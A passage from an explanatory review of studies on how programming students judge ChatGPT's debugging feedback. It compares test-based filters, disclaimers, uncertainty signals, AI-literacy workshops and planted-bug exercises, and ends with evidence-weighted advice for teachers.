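Ballestero-Ribó and Ortiz Martínez propose this filter but did not test it on students. GPT-4 Turbo reported bugs in 320 programs and named a real one in 206 of them (64%). By their figures, the filter would have withheld 103 false alarms, leaving 217 bug reports, 95% of which named a real bug.

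The filter would have caught the feedback on Run-length B, where the program worked. It would have missed the feedback on Palindromes B, where ChatGPT correctly said the program was faulty but gave the wrong reasons. It would also miss the comment about the counter, because the tests can check only ChatGPT's verdict on whether the program works. About a third of the feedback that passes the filter would still include an invented bug, usually alongside a real one.

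A course with tests can get most of this benefit more simply by running the tests first and consulting the LLM only about programs that fail. This also avoids the 103 false alarms, so the filter only has to catch the 21 false approvals.

Both approaches depend on the tests being right. When current models had to explain and fix the code in Farrag's experiment, the published rates imply that roughly 70% of their supposed false alarms were about programs that really were defective. A filter based on the original labels would have discarded those reports. With a strong model, it may be better to send disagreements to a teacher than to discard them.

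### Testing the reason as well

*Generating High-Precision Feedback for Programming Syntax Errors using Large Language Models* (2023) defines the two measures needed to evaluate a system that sometimes withholds feedback. Coverage is the share of faulty programs for which the student gets feedback, and precision is the share of that feedback that is good. A stricter filter usually raises precision and lowers coverage.

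*Automating Human Tutor-Style Programming Feedback* (2023) describes a filter that tests the explanation as well as the verdict. GPT-4 wrote a hint and a detailed explanation of the bug. GPT-3.5, a weaker model, then simulated a student by trying to repair the program using the explanation. The real student would see the hint only if the explanation helped. This filter would probably block the comment about the counter, since a simulated student who followed it would still have a broken program.

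Precision was about 95% on all three sets of programs, with coverage above 70%. At exactly those rates, of 100 students who asked for help, 30 would get no hint, 66 or 67 would get a good one, and three or four would get a poor one. Whether withholding hints is worthwhile depends on what those 30 students do next. If they can ask a teacher, they lose little, but if they paste the program into ordinary ChatGPT, the filter hasn't helped them.

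The filter worked less well when GPT-4 simulated the student, because GPT-4 tended to repair the program even when the explanation was wrong. Current models are much stronger, so they would presumably be even worse at simulating a beginner. The filter also needs a reliable way to check whether the repair worked. AI-written tests would be a poor choice, because many of those in Heickal and Lan's course were invalid.

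### More caution or better judgement

Most students use ChatGPT directly, so no teacher can filter its replies. Other remedies therefore try to change how students judge the replies. But a remedy can make students reject more wrong feedback just by making them reject more feedback of any kind, including correct feedback.

The Barcelona students accepted 76% of the correct feedback and 47% of the wrong feedback. Suppose a warning makes them more cautious, raising their threshold by 0.3 in the signal detection model used earlier. Suppose also that a different aid makes them better at telling correct feedback from wrong feedback, raising d′ by 0.3 without making them reject more correct feedback.

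| | Right feedback accepted | Wrong feedback accepted | Accuracy if 80% of feedback is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 76% | 47% | 71% |
| Warning | 66% | 36% | 66% |
| Aid to judgement | 76% | 36% | 74% |

Both remedies prevent the same number of wrong acceptances, but the warning lowers overall accuracy. A study that measures only how people respond to wrong feedback would not show this difference.

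### Shorter answers and constant doubt

In a 2026 experiment, Li, Song and colleagues tested a chatbot for a STEM subject with one version that gave shorter answers and another that expressed uncertainty in every answer. The design was quasi-experimental, so the results depend partly on a statistical model and not only on random assignment.

Learners who got the shorter answers were better at detecting errors of logic, though they did not consult other sources more. A reader can catch these errors from the answer alone. For example, an LLM might write, "The counter starts at 1 and the loop starts at the second character, so the program counts the first character twice." Both premises are true, but together they show that the program counts the first character once. A student might notice this error in a single sentence but miss it if the premises are three paragraphs apart. If the LLM instead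 makes a false claim about how Python's `range` works, a shorter answer doesn't make the error easier to notice.

This suggests that length affects how well people judge at least one kind of error, although the learners here were not debugging programs. The Aalto data could not show this effect.

The chatbot that expressed uncertainty in every answer led learners to adopt fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. This may be because learners can't tell which answers to doubt when every answer is hedged. Li, Song and colleagues conclude that the uncertainty signal needs to be more credible. They also write about keeping learners engaged "despite chatbot disuse", which suggests that some learners responded by using the chatbot less.

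If a chatbot hedged only when it was unsure, an answer without a hedge would signal confidence. Interviewees in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) wanted confidence ratings so they would know when to check an answer. One took a high rating to mean that the answer had already been checked ("you double-checked, you verified"). For someone who reads ratings that way, a high rating on the comment about the counter would be worse than no rating.

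### Telling students that the AI makes mistakes

A general disclaimer is the easiest remedy to add. In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested one with 199 students in Canada, who were not novices but were taking an upper-year database course. The students answered a difficult question with several possible correct options, and could then revise their answer with help from a tutor based on GPT-4. For some students, the tutor ended its replies with a reminder such as "Remember to double-check your analysis for accuracy."

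The tutor often handled this question badly, which the researchers had not planned. On average, students lost 0.10 of a possible 1 mark by revising their answer, yet became almost one point more confident in it on a seven-point scale. Students who saw the disclaimer lost 0.05 and the others lost 0.14 (p = 0.06). Those who saw it also changed slightly fewer of their selected options (1.04 compared with 1.26, p = 0.19).

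Bo, Kumar and colleagues recommend disclaimers on this basis, but the evidence is weak, because neither difference reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance. The advice was also so often poor that students could have protected their marks by ignoring the tutor altogether. The experiment can't show whether the disclaimer would have put them off good advice too.

With the disclaimer, students wrote longer messages to the tutor, averaging 26 words instead of 22 (p = 0.03), which was one sign that it made them think more. But *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which tested a similar disclaimer, warns that a fixed message may stop working in long-term use.

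Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026), in *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, studied 252 seventh-graders in Tokyo who used a maths tutor with a fox character called Maddox. Some pupils saw a message saying that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about its guidance. The others saw only a request to read its messages carefully. Maddox made no mistakes, because the researchers had set all its hints in advance.

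Pupils who were warned to doubt the hints asked for more of them, 1.09 per step compared with 0.75 in the other group (p = 0.02). Error rates and time per step did not differ significantly between the groups. The warned pupils may have been checking one hint against the next, or they may have felt less sure of themselves. The study included no wrong hints, so it could not test whether a warning helps pupils catch them.

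According to TRR 318, a German research centre, Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau ran experiments in which people classified images with advice from an AI that became less accurate over time. Urging participants to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it.

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave high school seniors maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. A randomly chosen group first read a text about how ChatGPT works, what its limits are and how to use it. Students adopted 52.1% of the wrong recommendations. The text did not significantly reduce this, and it made students ignore more of the correct recommendations. This is a worse result than that of the warning in the table above, which reduced acceptance of wrong advice.

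Students already commonly get things wrong by ignoring good advice. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) analysed about 315 quiz attempts in which students consulted ChatGPT. In 46 attempts, students ignored correct advice and answered incorrectly, while in 13 they followed incorrect advice to a wrong answer. ChatGPT was presumably right more often than not, so there was more good advice to ignore. When an LLM is accurate, most of the feedback that a wary student rejects will be right.

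### Practice at judging AI answers

Practice may do more than reading about wrong feedback to help students catch it. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave French pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop on how LLMs work and fail. The pupils discussed flawed answers together, then worked in small groups to predict whether a prompt would get a good answer, try it and revise it.

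Two days later, 76 of these pupils and 40 who had not attended used an LLM to solve six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts were likely to get poor answers because they left out important information.

| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Good prompts accepted | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Weak prompts accepted | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Follow-up question after accepting a weak prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |

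Pupils who took the workshop were more cautious mostly about the weak prompts, as they should be if the remedy is useful. Their d′ for prompts, which measures how well they told good prompts from weak ones, was 0.53, compared with 0.28 for pupils without the workshop, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). When judging whether the LLM's answers were correct, workshop pupils were significantly better at distinguishing answers to good prompts from answers to weak ones (p = 0.012).

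This is the most encouraging result for training, but it comes from one school and a different subject. The timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, so the groups may already have differed. The study also does not show whether the effect lasts beyond two days.

### Planted bugs in Auckland

Pădurean and colleagues added this kind of practice to an introductory C course by planting bugs in AI-written code. In 2025, students did a graded take-home lab with five tasks and had to solve two for credit. To plant a bug, the system prompted the model that had written the code to write five faulty versions, then showed the student the first one that ran but failed the tests. One bug made a counter go up by 2 instead of 1, and another made a loop start one position past the end of a list.

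Students also received code that failed without tampering, often because they had described the task incompletely or incorrectly. This makes it possible to compare how the 917 students responded to the first faulty code they saw in each task.

| | Planted bug | Unplanted bug |
|---|---|---|
| Edited the code first | 68% | 45% |
| Asked the AI again first | 31% | 52% |
| Succeeded with that response | 90% | 51% |
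| Size of the typical edit | 4 characters | 24 characters |

(When students asked again, the researchers counted it as a success if the AI's new code passed the tests before the system planted another bug in it.)

Students found the planted bugs much easier to deal with, as expected when the rest of the code was known to work. The exercise got them to read and repair code instead of repeatedly asking for new versions. But they already knew from the warning and the tests that the code was faulty, so the 90% figure is weak evidence of how often they would notice a bug on their own.

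About 52% of students agreed that it was easy to locate and fix the bugs, and about 64% said they understood their own code better than the AI's. One student wrote that "the tiniest errors will be what throw you off". Another decided to try writing code alone first and then "only implement code that you understand" from the AI.

The researchers did not test whether any of this carried over to errors that nobody had planted, and they had no comparison group without planted bugs. Some bugs were unplanted, but the researchers did not examine whether students got better at handling them with practice.

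The design is also weak as training in judgement because almost all the code was faulty. A student who assumed that everything was wrong would have done very well in the lab, but would then reject a lot of correct code elsewhere. An exercise on debugging feedback could avoid this by mixing true and false comments on both faulty and working programs. Students would judge each comment, find an input that supports their judgement, and only then see the answer.

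Such an exercise would also give students a record of their own mistakes. They might need one, because in the Florida pilot with 50 students, Pitts and colleagues found that students' sense of how much they over-relied on the chatbot only partly matched their behaviour (a correlation of 0.36). Nobody appears to have tested this kind of exercise with novice programmers.

Students who have a way to check feedback may not use it. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found in *The Decision to Verify* that people searching for information kept relying on a chatbot's answers even when they had fact-checking tools. Some people always checked and others never did. Exercises that require a check would at least get students who never check to do so, though perhaps only during the exercise.

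### What a teacher can do now

The best-supported step is to give students a thorough set of tests to run before they ask ChatGPT for help. If a program passes, the student has no reason to ask what is wrong with it, so this avoids the situation where the Barcelona students did worst. The evidence is strong but narrow. Tests don't help students recognise bugs that ChatGPT invents in failing programs, and a weak set of tests will miss real bugs.

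A teacher who runs the course's own AI tool can also filter its feedback. There is moderately good evidence that filtering removes a lot of wrong feedback, but it comes from tests of old models, and neither filter's evaluation measured what students learned. It would be sensible to tell students when the tool has withheld a hint, so that they don't assume their code is correct.

The Barcelona students' accounts give some support for teaching students to turn a comment into a prediction and test it by running the original program, but no trial has compared novices taught this method with another group.

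The Auckland study shows that a large first course can run exercises with planted errors and that students will do them, but it is unknown whether this teaches them to catch other errors. A teacher who tries these exercises should include plenty of correct examples. A short workshop where students practise judging AI answers is also worth trying, though the evidence for it is one promising study outside programming.

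Asking the LLM to describe one problem at a time, in a few sentences, takes almost no effort, but the evidence that this helps students catch errors is limited to errors of logic.

The evidence is weakest for general warnings. If a teacher wants to warn students, it is probably better to name specific risks, for example that an LLM may report bugs in a working program or give a false explanation alongside a fix that works. Specific warnings tell students what to check, although no study has compared them with general ones.
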